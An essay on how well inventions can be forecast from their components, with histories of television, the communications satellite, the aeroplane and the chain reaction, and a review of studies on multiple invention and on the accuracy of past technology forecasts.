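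Campbell Swinton was wrong to dismiss machinery, at least for a first demonstration. He said in 1924 that a picture of 10,000 patches would be of very little value, and Wireless World introduced his lecture with a warning about "almost insurmountable difficulties". Less than two years later, John Logie Baird demonstrated mechanical television in London. Bell Labs followed in 1927 with a picture of 50 rows of 50 lamps, or 2,500 patches. Both got around the known gap by accepting a much worse picture than Campbell Swinton had in mind. It is therefore hard to predict when a technology will "work" unless the forecaster says how well it must work.

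By 1935 television had all the components it needed, but a forecast of how fast it would spread was still much too optimistic. According to the newspaper report *Talkies in the Home*, Captain A. G. D. West, the technical director of Baird's company, said that at the present rate of progress television would be in every home within three years. When war closed the BBC's service in 1939, Britain had about 20,000 sets.

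### The communications satellite

In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke made a proposal that he could support with calculations, and it did far better than his much later list of predictions, which mostly failed. *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (Clarke, 1945) proposed putting a relay station in orbit to extend the range of television. Ordinary long-distance radio bounces off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, but television signals do not, so one transmitter served an area only about a hundred miles across. A chain of relay stations on the ground could cover a small country at great expense, but it could not cross an ocean.

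A satellite 42,000 km from the earth's centre takes 24 hours to orbit, so above the equator it stays over the same spot. Aerials on the ground can stay pointed at it, and three such satellites can serve almost the whole globe. Clarke took the idea of a space station from earlier writers, including Hermann Noordung, who had described one in this orbit in 1928. Clarke called his scheme "a logical extension of developments in the last ten years". The German V2 had shown that large rockets worked, engineers were already relaying radio signals on the ground, and solar-powered steam engines ran in hot countries.

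His estimate of the radio power was the strongest part of the argument. Suppose that a listener needs a signal of 50 microvolts per metre, the American standard for FM radio. For a simple aerial 42,000 km away, the power in watts is

(0.00005 × 42,000,000 ÷ 6.85)² ≈ 94,000,

where 6.85 is a constant for that type of aerial. An aerial that aimed its output at the earth would need about one-eightieth as much, or 1.2 kilowatts. London's television transmitter was using about 3 kilowatts to reach people less than fifty miles away.

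The main known gap was the rocket. The speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its mass ratio, which is its mass at launch divided by its mass once the fuel is gone. Clarke wanted 10 km a second from an exhaust speed of 3.3 km a second, which requires a mass ratio of about 20. Allowing for gravity during the climb raised the ratio to 37. He concluded that a single-stage rocket couldn't manage this but a multi-stage rocket could.

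That calculation covers only the lowest orbit. A satellite needs roughly another 4 km a second to move from there to the 24-hour orbit, which would raise the ratio to about 124. Clarke left this out, so he was too optimistic when he wrote that the station required rockets only twice as fast as those already being designed. The mistake did not make the proposal unworkable, because he cited a construction method that could reach ratios of 1,000.

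He also admitted that nobody had direct evidence that radio waves could pass between the ground and space, and suggested testing this with a leftover V2 or by bouncing a signal off the moon. American army engineers picked up a radar echo from the moon in January 1946, three months after his article appeared.

Clarke expected a crew to live on the station, with laboratories and a regular rocket service to relieve them. He did not say that they would repair the radio equipment, but with 1945 technology somebody would have had to. A station with 1,000 vacuum tubes that lasted 10,000 hours on average would have had a tube fail about every ten hours. Transistors last far longer and use much less power. Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic in 1962, carried about a thousand transistors and a single vacuum tube, which amplified the outgoing signal. Silicon solar cells, which Bell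 Labs introduced in 1954, replaced the steam engine. Clarke had mentioned that "photoelectric developments" might capture sunlight more directly.

The pocket telephone had to wait for the transistor, which its forecasters did not know it needed. The same unforeseen component made the satellite practical sooner. Clarke's design might have worked with vacuum tubes, but only with people aboard, and nobody has yet built a crewed station in that orbit. Components that forecasters fail to imagine can therefore bring an invention forward as well as hold it back. Satellites also faced an unforeseen hazard in the belts of trapped radiation around the earth, which physicists discovered only in 1958. Radiation damage helped to end Telstar's working life within months.

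Clarke was vague about when the relay would be built. He expected unmanned rockets in orbit in "a few more years" and manned ones a little later. He also warned that the local television networks then being planned might last only 20 to 30 years, which implies that satellites would replace them between about 1965 and 1975. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications* gives the launch date of Early Bird, the first commercial satellite in the 24-hour orbit, as 6 April 1965. In an article on American Heritage's site, Clarke counted the idea as first realised in December 1958, when a satellite broadcast a message from President Eisenhower. That is a generous reading, because the satellite was in a low orbit and the message was a recording.

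Early Bird's date fits Clarke's forecast well, but the advice he drew from the forecast was poor. He thought long-distance relay chains on the ground were hardly worth building. AT&T opened one across the United States in 1951, and without it Americans would have waited more than a decade for coast-to-coast television. Satellites did not make local transmitters obsolete either.

Clarke also doubted that atomic-powered rockets would take as long as twenty years. According to Lakdiva, he sent the article to the magazine on 13 August 1945, a week after the bombing of Hiroshima, which may explain his confidence. No country has launched anything with an atomic rocket. Clarke could give exhaust speeds and mass ratios for chemical rockets, but for atomic rockets he had only a new source of energy, without an engine to use it.

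### The aeroplane

Well-informed people disagreed about whether a heavier-than-air machine could carry a person, almost until one did. Yet wings, propellers and light engines had all been demonstrated by 1896. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in Germany before a crash killed him that year. Hiram Maxim's huge steam-driven machine briefly lifted off its track in 1894, and Samuel Langley flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile in 1896. Nobody had yet combined these components in a machine that a person could ride and steer.

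The engineer Octave Chanute surveyed earlier attempts at flight in *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894). He divided flight into ten problems, including the engine, the wings, steering and a safe landing. He judged that keeping the machine balanced in the air was the hardest, but he thought all ten could be solved. A reader in 1894 could therefore have learned to watch for progress on balance, though Chanute could not say how anyone would achieve it.

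In *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901, Simon Newcomb, the most eminent American astronomer of the day, argued that as a flying machine gets larger, its weight grows faster than its wing area. Doubling every dimension makes the wing area four times as large but the weight eight times as large. Newcomb suggested that the first successful flyer might be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that a useful one would need a new metal or a new force.

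The geometry is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can support its extra weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast. It then needs about 1.4 times as much power for each kilogram. Newcomb's objection therefore depended on whether an engine could be light enough for its power.

We can estimate how light from the machine that Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in December 1903. It weighed about 340 kg with its pilot, a force of roughly 3,300 newtons, and moved through the air at about 14 metres a second. If the drag was one-seventh of the weight, the propellers had to deliver

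3,300 ÷ 7 × 14 = 6,600 watts.

If the propellers wasted a quarter of the engine's output, the engine had to supply 8,800 watts, or about 12 horsepower. The Wrights' engine produced about that much and weighed about 80 kg. Their mechanic built it in their bicycle workshop without using a new metal or a new force.

Control was harder. Lilienthal had steered by swinging his body, which becomes less effective as the machine gets heavier. The Wrights twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, which let the pilot tilt the machine or level it after a gust. In 1901 they found that this could also swing the nose the wrong way, because the wing with more lift also had more drag. They fixed this in 1902 with a movable rudder. Chanute had listed balance and steering as separate problems, but nobody had identified this interaction between them, so it was an unknown gap. Another unknown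 gap was an error in the standard lift formula, which used a figure about 50% too high. The Wrights had to test small wings in a wind tunnel before they could trust their designs.

Langley's full-sized machine suggests that engine power was no longer the main obstacle by 1903. Its engine produced 52 horsepower, more than four times as much as the Wrights' engine, and weighed about the same. The machine still fell into the Potomac River in October and again in December. Langley had enlarged a model that balanced itself, and his pilot had no practice controlling the full-sized version. But both crashes happened at launch, and historians have also blamed the catapult and a weak frame, so the crashes do not clearly show how much control mattered.

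Two weeks after the first crash, Newcomb wrote in *The Independent* that flight might be one of the problems people could never solve. The Wrights flew eight weeks later. H. G. Wells had been much closer in *Anticipations* (1901), which said that an aeroplane would very probably have flown and returned safely before 1950. He was right, but his deadline was almost fifty years away, and he doubted that flying would ever matter much for transport.

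Even Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that, after the disappointing trials of 1901, he had told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. He knew the state of the components as well as anyone, yet the brothers flew about two years later. In September 1901, at Chanute's invitation, he described their experiments to engineers in Chicago, who published his account. Newcomb's doubts of 1903 therefore did not reflect all the published evidence, but he could not have learned from Wilbur's account when people would fly.

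### The nuclear chain reaction

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933. He had read a newspaper report in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, dismissed hopes of useful atomic power as "moonshine". James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Because a neutron has no electric charge, a nucleus does not repel it. Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more.

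Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on how many further reactions each reaction causes on average. If the number is 2, a single reaction grows after 80 rounds to 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If the number is 0.9, 1,000 reactions dwindle to fewer than one after 66 rounds. A self-sustaining chain reaction therefore depended on finding an element that could keep the number at 1 or above.

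Szilard could describe this component exactly, so it was a known gap, but he had no evidence that it existed. Crookes, by contrast, had asked for better versions of receivers that already worked. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. He suspected beryllium and later indium, but could not get the money to test every element. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, that there was no longer any reason to maintain it.

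In the same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann sent off a paper from Berlin reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process called nuclear fission. Several laboratories had been causing fission, the decisive component, for four years without recognising it, starting with Enrico Fermi's group in Rome in 1934. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested that year that the nucleus might break into large pieces, but few physicists took her seriously.

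Once physicists accepted fission, they could work out from numbers they already had that it might release neutrons. A common uranium nucleus contains 92 protons and 146 neutrons. Splitting it into barium, with 56 protons, and krypton, with 36, accounts for all the protons. But the heaviest stable forms of barium and krypton contain only 82 and 50 neutrons, a total of 132, which leaves 14 extra. Some of these could turn into protons through radioactive decay, and some might fly out at once and split other nuclei.

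Niels Bohr announced the discovery of fission to American physicists in January 1939. By March, Szilard and Fermi's colleagues in New York and a team under Frédéric Joliot in Paris had found the extra neutrons that fission releases. In April, two chemists in Hamburg told the German War Office that the discovery might lead to an explosive, and physicists in Leningrad were making similar measurements. Szilard had been almost alone with the idea of a chain reaction in 1933, when it required unusual insight, but by 1939 any competent nuclear physicist who had heard about fission could reach it within weeks.

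Even people who saw the possibility were not confident of it. Szilard recalled that early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked, said he meant about 10%. Few numerical estimates from well-informed contemporaries survive, and this one relies on Szilard's memory. Bohr thought for some time that a bomb would be impractical, because only the rare form of uranium, less than 1% of the natural metal, splits easily with slow neutrons.

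Fermi's group started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, after finding graphite pure enough to slow the neutrons without absorbing too many of them. One unknown gap remained, and it appeared in September 1944, when the first large reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, shut down on its own within hours of reaching high power. Fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons far more strongly than anyone had expected. But the engineers at the chemical company DuPont had built the reactor with room for about 500 more tubes of uranium than the physicists had asked for, and loading the extra tubes kept it running.

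## Why do inventions tend to follow soon after their components?

In early 1939, teams in New York and Paris both found that fission releases extra neutrons. Both teams had recently learned of fission, had similar equipment, and wanted to know whether it released neutrons. Sociologists and economists have long explained inventions in much this way. If an invention combines things that already exist, anyone who has those things and a reason to combine them may be able to make it, and several people may do so at about the same time.

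### Invention as combination

The American sociologist William Ogburn developed one version of this explanation from the 1920s onwards. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, quotes his definition of an invention as "the combination of known elements into a new element". Ogburn thought that most inventions were slight improvements on existing devices. He compared the growth of inventions to compound interest, because each new one joins the stock from which people make later ones. Doubling a stock of components from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900. Critics have regularly disputed the exponential curve Ogburn drew for inventions. Most pairs are useless, so a rise in possible combinations need not bring an equal rise in inventions.

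The economist Brian Arthur later made combination the centre of a theory of technology. In 2006 he and Wolfgang Polak tested it in a computer simulation. Their program joined simple logic circuits at random, kept any result that performed a task on a list of useful tasks, and used those as components for new circuits. It eventually produced circuits that could add binary numbers, but only after it had found simpler circuits to build them from. Joining the simplest parts at random in a single step would almost never have produced them, because the number of possible circuits of that size is enormous.

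The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "the adjacent possible" for the inventions that lie one step from what already exists, a set that grows with each invention. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the turning mechanism of the Colt revolver for a camera that took several pictures in quick succession. The scientist Étienne-Jules Marey improved on it with a "photographic gun", which probably influenced Thomas Edison's film camera of 1891. Someone trying to predict Janssen's camera in 1870 needed to know only about revolvers and photography, but to predict Edison's they would also have had to guess the inventions in between. This is why McCurdy limited his claim about wireless telephony to the next step.

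Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who describes the history of these cameras in the magazine Asterisk, has drawn thousands of years of such steps as a "tech tree", with an arrow from each technology to any later one it helped to bring about. The tree is a directed acyclic graph, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. It has more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections, about 1.1 connections per technology. Most inventions need several components, so the tree must leave out most of the prerequisites, and Fortier-Dubois says that many connections are still to be added. He also says that nobody can extrapolate from it to the next big technology. The tree contains only inventions that people made, so it cannot show how many plausible combinations came to nothing.

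Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, measured combination in U.S. patents granted between 1790 and 2010. Patent examiners give each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. Over the whole period, 77% of patents had at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. About 60% of patents used a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, and this rate hardly changed in two centuries. New codes became much rarer after about 1870. Since then, inventors have mostly combined kinds of technology that the patent office already recognised.

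These figures support the idea that inventions are combinations, but they are poor evidence about what anyone could have foreseen. When the patent office adds a code, it also reclassifies older patents that used the same technology, so the records describe the components as later examiners understood them. The codes also cover only what is new in a patent and leave out the ordinary parts the invention needs.

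Knowing the components also leaves far too many possibilities. There are about 161,000 codes, which can form

161,000 × 160,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 13 billion

pairs, and many patents combine more than two. Inventors who chose combinations at random would hardly ever choose the same one twice, yet about 40% of patents reuse an earlier combination. Youn and colleagues suggest that inventors' skills, existing markets and the uselessness of most combinations narrow the search. A forecaster can narrow it in the same way, by starting from something that people already want to do.

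### Different devices for the same function

Gilfillan, who in 1912 had predicted television in the home, used the term "equivalent inventions" for different devices that serve the same function. Oars, sails, paddle wheels and screw propellers, for example, all move ships. He wrote a history of the ship to support his theory, and Ballandonne (2017), in *On Geniuses and Heroes*, quotes his view that important inventions grow "by petty accretions, not by sudden and heroic creation". A function can therefore last for centuries while people replace every part of the device that performs it.

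When several inventions could serve the same function, it is easier to predict that one of them will work than to predict which one. Suppose that engineers are trying five approaches to the same problem, each with an independent 30% chance of working within twenty years. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so a forecaster can be much more confident that the problem will be solved than that a particular approach will work. Even an approach that works may be replaced by another. Baird's mechanical television worked before Campbell Swinton's electronic method did, but the electronic method replaced it.

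The same distinction affects any count of inventors, because the more broadly a historian defines an invention, the more inventors it will seem to have had. Carl Gustaf de Laval built a steam turbine in 1882, and Charles Parsons built a different type in 1884. They made the same invention only if "steam turbine" means a function rather than a particular design.

### How often do several people make the same invention?

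In 1922 Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They took it as evidence that inventions depend more on the state of a culture than on exceptional individuals. The psychologist Floyd Allport, in *Social Change* (1924), summarised Ogburn's position as a claim that culture makes inventions "possible, and in fact inevitable". According to Godin, Ogburn was more cautious by the 1940s and treated this as a matter of probability. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 multiple discoveries and noted that scholars had been describing the phenomenon, apparently independently, since at least the early nineteenth century.

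A list of multiples cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out inventions with only one inventor. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* on his site Construction Physics, therefore used a Wikipedia timeline that others had compiled for a different purpose. He took about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for rivals to each. He found some kind of multiple effort for 105 (55%), and for 72 (38%) more than one person had succeeded or come close. Neither share varied clearly between kinds of invention. The broader share also did not change much over time, though successes and near-successes may have become somewhat less common in the twentieth century.

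Potter's broader count of 105 includes serious attempts that failed and written descriptions of a mechanism that might have worked. It includes Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor, though he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time. Bell Labs demonstrated its transistor two decades later. Lilienfeld's patent shows that a second person could think of the invention, but also that a component was missing. The 72 cases in the narrower count are better evidence that the components were ready. They include stainless steel, which seven men in four countries discovered without knowing of one another, and the electron microscope, which a Berlin team and Reinhold Rüdenberg invented separately in 1931 and 1932.

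Potter offers two reasons for these coincidences. When a new possibility appears, many people think of similar uses for it, as they did when they thought of using steam engines to power vehicles. An important problem also attracts many people, who then draw on the same available materials and techniques. Explosions caused by miners' lamps, for example, led several inventors to work on safety lamps. If many inventors could see that a combination was worth trying, a forecaster who predicted it may have needed no more insight than they did.

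It is often hard to tell whether inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock seems to have started only after he obtained a sample of Goodyear's product. Potter tried to exclude such cases and otherwise generally trusted the historical literature. His sample also consists of famous inventions, which are the most likely to have had rival inventors and to have had historians look for those rivals.

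Even so, Potter found fewer multiples than some writers have claimed. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, says surveys show two or more teams inventing "almost all" significant technologies at nearly the same time. But 85 of the 190 inventions in Potter's sample had no known rival, even by his loosest definition. Lemley adds that inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or a failed experiment. Vulcanised rubber seems to fit, since it owed much to luck, and a forecaster could hardly have predicted when it would be invented by tracking its ingredients.

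Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure these rates and finds them far lower for ordinary research. The table lists his main examples alongside Potter's.

| Sample | Share with more than one inventor or discoverer |
|---|---|
| Important inventions, 1800–1970 (Potter) | 38% with several successes or near-successes |
| Research projects, from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | About 2.5% |
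| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–11 | 5.6%, probably an overestimate |
| U.S. patents, from disputes over who invented first | 0.02% |

The rows measure slightly different things. Clancy infers the 2.5% from the 1.2% of academics who said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If people are halfway through a project on average, about twice as many will be beaten by the end. The patent figure counts only cases in which two applicants claimed the same invention and the patent office had to choose between them. Using patent applications that examiners rejected as not new, Clancy estimates that people reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions within a later decade. He puts little weight on that number because some of those applicants may have been copying.

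Importance probably explains much of the difference between the famous inventions and the rest. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that scientists competed most over protein structures that looked likely to attract many citations. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. A low average can therefore hide a few crowded races, often for things that forecasters write about.

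Clancy thinks ideas are most at risk of being missed when people recognise their importance only later. Potter answers that his list includes some such ideas, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples. But he did not calculate a separate rate for them, so he calls the evidence weak.

### How much could be chance?

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton objected in the late 1970s that chance alone would produce many multiples, even if no invention were inevitable. Suppose that 1,000 inventors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a particular invention, so that on average one of them makes it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The Poisson distribution gives the general rule. If the average number of inventors is m, the chance that exactly k people make the invention is

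mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

When m is 1, there is a 37% chance that nobody makes the invention, a 37% chance that one person does and a 26% chance that two or more do. Multiples would then be common even though people would miss more than a third of the inventions they could have made.

The model fits Merton's data fairly well. With an average of one inventor, about 70% of multiples should have two inventors, 23% should have three and 7% should have four or more. Of Merton's 261 cases, 179 (69%) had two, 51 (20%) had three and 31 (12%) had four or more. The surplus of cases with four or more inventors suggests that some inventions attracted more people than others, so a single average cannot describe them all.

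Potter's count includes only inventions that somebody made, so comparing the model with it means excluding the 37% that nobody makes. Of the remaining 63%, multiples make up 26 out of every 63, or about 42%. Potter found 38%. To match his figure, the average would have to be about 0.9 inventors, and people would miss 41% of possible inventions. If his looser count of 105 is right, the average rises to 1.4 and the share missed falls to 24%. The 2.9% rate for proteins implies an average of 0.06, with 94% missed.

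These percentages are not reliable estimates of how many inventions the world has missed. Nobody can count inventions that were never made, and the calculation assumes that every possible invention has the same average number of inventors, which Hill and Stein's results contradict. An invention that many people want might average 3 inventors, which would leave only a 5% chance that nobody makes it.

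Simonton's argument therefore weakens the inference that an invention was bound to happen because several people made it. The argument is compatible with the claim that components matter, because his model does not explain what determines the average number of people who make an invention. Before engines were light enough, the average number of people who could build a working aeroplane was zero, however many tried. Once the last component is available, the average can rise quickly.

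An invention also comes closer to being inevitable the longer people have to make it. Clancy calculates that an idea with a 2–3% chance of being published each year has a 54–67% chance of still being unpublished after twenty years. If the annual chance is 10%, as it might be for an important idea, the chance of it still being unpublished is only 12%. After fifty years, these chances would fall to 22–36% for the ordinary idea and about 0.5% for the important one. These figures assume that the annual chance stays constant, which it may not, since researchers can lose interest in a subject or find new tools for it.

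Wars and closed borders offer a more direct test, because they keep researchers from learning what others have done. If existing knowledge made the next discovery nearly inevitable, two separated groups should keep finding much the same things. During the First World War, the titles of scientific papers from the opposing sides grew less alike each year. Soviet and American mathematicians also worked on different subjects during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when a Soviet colleague told him that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

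This is evidence against strict inevitability, but mostly in the details of what gets discovered. The study of wartime papers compared their topics, so it doesn't show whether both sides made the same major discoveries. Clancy also notes that the most important Soviet results may have reached the West anyway. He concludes that the main body of knowledge would probably grow in much the same way without any particular discoverer, but many of its branches would not.

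### How long do inventions wait?

Inventions made independently by more than one person give some indirect evidence about how soon inventions follow their components. Suppose that once its components are ready, an invention has a constant 10% chance each year of occurring to someone. The average wait is then about ten years, and so is the average gap before a second person makes it independently. When two people make an invention within a year of each other, the annual chance was probably high, and the invention probably followed soon after its components. But news of the first success usually stops other people from trying, so historians mostly record rivals who were close behind. This makes the recorded gaps shorter than they would have been if others had kept trying.

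Estimating the wait directly requires knowing when each invention became possible. In 2026, again on Construction Physics, Potter listed 190 inventions and used an AI model to estimate this date for 166 of them. Such dates are much less certain than the date of a patent. If the model omits a necessary component, the date may be too early and the wait looks too long. If it mistakes the last improvement before the invention for the last necessary component, the wait looks too short. The model was also trained on accounts written after the inventions appeared, so hindsight can affect its estimates much as it affects a historian's. The 24 inventions without dates may be the ones whose requirements are hardest to identify. If so, omitting them would distort the results further.

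Earlier researchers measured the delay before an invention's arrival using different starting and end points. Ogburn and Gilfillan estimated in 1933 that the time from an invention's origin to its readiness for sale ranged from two years to several hundred, with a median of 33 years. In *The Sociology of Invention* (1935), Gilfillan divided the process into stages. On average, 176 years passed between the first thought of an invention and the first working machine or patent, then 24 more before its first practical use, 14 more before commercial success and 12 more before it was important.

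These intervals are consistent with the claim that inventions follow soon after their components, because the 176 years include all the time when people could imagine the invention but had no means of making it. People imagined flying, for example, long before anyone had a suitable engine. The intervals also show how far off a forecast can be when it starts from the wrong event. Someone who expects an invention soon because people are talking about it may be more than a century early. Even after a working machine exists, the invention takes another fifty years to become important, on Gilfillan's averages. The 83 years between Fessenden's first speech by radio and commercial cellular service in Chicago were longer than that average, but not extremely so.

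Even when every component is ready, some delay is normal. Crawford (2022) argues in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* that the delay should be measured only from when an invention is technically possible and someone would pay for it. Someone then has to have the idea, find the time and money, and work through failed versions. He would not be surprised by a wait of many years for a recent invention, several decades for one in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, or centuries for an older one. He argues that waits have shortened partly because there are more researchers and they communicate faster. More than a decade passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and its development into a drug, but only several years passed between the first popular smartphones and successful ride-hailing apps.

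Crawford regards the electronic computer as a model case of an invention that could not be built until a component existed. Governments and businesses badly wanted faster calculation, and engineers had already built machines that used electrical relays. ENIAC, completed in 1945, used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes and multiplied over 2,000 times faster than one of the relay machines. Crawford is therefore confident that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum tube amplifier, which he dates to 1907. He is unsure whether engineers spent the 38 years between the amplifier and ENIAC waiting for more reliable tubes or lacked the right idea.

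An invention that seems overdue may have depended on a newer part, material or manufacturing process, even one that seems too minor to mention. In *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, Crawford recalls overlooking such a part in the draisine, an early bicycle without pedals. He had described it as a wooden machine with iron tyres. Both materials were ancient, so it seemed that someone could have built it many centuries earlier. The writer Nick Szabo then told him that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that may have been essential for reducing friction. Similarly, navies did not use flag-based messaging systems until the late 1700s, although flags are ancient. Crawford thinks they first needed a telescope on each ship, since sailors could not otherwise make out the flags at a distance.

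This argument can explain too much, because a historian with enough parts to choose from can nearly always find one that arrived shortly before the invention. Crawford says he cannot immediately think of a delay that his model fails to explain, but this would be stronger evidence for the model if it ruled some delays out. The hourglass is a hard case for the model. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Perhaps the hourglass needed better glass than the Romans could make, or perhaps people were content with water clocks. Deciding between these explanations would require finding failed attempts at hourglasses or trying to make one by Roman methods.

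Crawford overlooked the ball bearings about two hundred years after Karl Drais built his machine, even though descriptions of it were easy to find by then. A forecaster has to list an invention's parts before anyone has built it.

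## How accurate have technology forecasts been?

Estimating how often technology forecasts fail requires collections that include the failed predictions as well as the successful ones, like Watkins's page of predictions for 2001. People who have graded such collections usually found that between a third and a half of the forecasts came true. But individual scores range from a few per cent to more than 80%, partly because the graders disagreed about what counted as correct.

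*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Counting predictions that were not yet fulfilled was generous, since even the most recent predictions were about 36 years old.

People with general technical expertise made forecasts that were at most slightly more accurate than others', and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. This may be because anyone who followed the news could see which components existed, which would fit the claim that naming the next invention takes little unusual insight. But experts would also have had little advantage if nobody could tell which components mattered, so the result does not show whether the claim is true.

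Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technical changes, as one would expect if they were reasoning from components. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The most closely studied list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. It named 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 meant a good one that had come true. A 3 meant it might still happen, a 4 that it was wrong, and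 a 5 that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

Under this rule, a single judge could make a forecast fail. If seven judges gave it a 2, meaning they thought it had come true, and the eighth gave it a 3, the average would be 17 ÷ 8, or about 2.1, and the forecast would fail. If one of the seven found it remarkable and gave it a 1 instead, it would pass. The score therefore mixes how accurate a forecast was with how impressive it seemed 35 years later.

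Albright also divided the list into nine fields, including transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were accurate, while no other field did better than about 50%.

The four best-rated forecasts were for cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. All four built on demonstrated components. In 1967, businesses already used computers, the communications satellite Early Bird was in orbit, and the first laser was seven years old. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were for human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years, and nobody had demonstrated either.

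The other two forecasts, nuclear explosives for purposes such as excavation and mining, and inexpensive missile defence, are harder to reconcile with the claim about components. An American nuclear test in 1962 had dug a crater almost 400 metres wide, and American missiles had intercepted test warheads the same year. The main devices worked, but fallout ruled out the use of the explosives, and stopping a large attack with missiles would have cost too much. The panel's low rating for nuclear explosives is debatable, because the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred for civil purposes, such as creating underground storage and putting out fires at gas wells.

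Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score than 45%. They wrote that a responsible opinion could be found for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they meant that 90–95% of the innovations would arrive. His evidence is a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one in favour, or a probability of 83%, so each innovation on the first list should have had a chance above 83% if it was more likely than those on the second.

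Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener thought 90–95% of the items each had perhaps a 65–90% chance of happening. Even at 65%, 90 items would produce 58 or 59 correct forecasts on average, before counting the other ten. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading, though much less so on the milder one.

The 45% figure does not measure the forecasters' skill. Judging skill would require knowing what probability a well-informed person of the time would have given each innovation, and Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967. Suppose that a forecaster gets five of ten predictions right. That is a poor result if informed contemporaries would have given each prediction an 80% chance, because eight should have come true, but an extraordinary one if they would have given each a 10% chance, because only one should have.

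### Forecasts with dates

Kahn and Wiener's innovations could arrive at any time before 2001, which is an easier test than naming a year. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) studied how nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method and time horizon, affected its accuracy. Their work grew out of an analysis of 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon. A 1990 forecast for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

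By this rule, about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, according to the summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them a larger error in years. For example, a 20-year forecast could be six years early or late and still count as a success.

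Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when something would happen. Expert forecasts were the most likely to have come true at some point, though not necessarily on time. The wireless forecasters were similarly weak on timing, often naming the right function but expecting it far too soon.

A later study by the same research group, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), complicates the result about long horizons. It applied the 30% rule to forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had helped to choose. The forecasts covered population, the economy, energy and natural resources as well as technology. Researchers at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology looked for evidence of whether and when each forecast event had occurred, usually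 from at least two sources, and a senior analyst checked their work.

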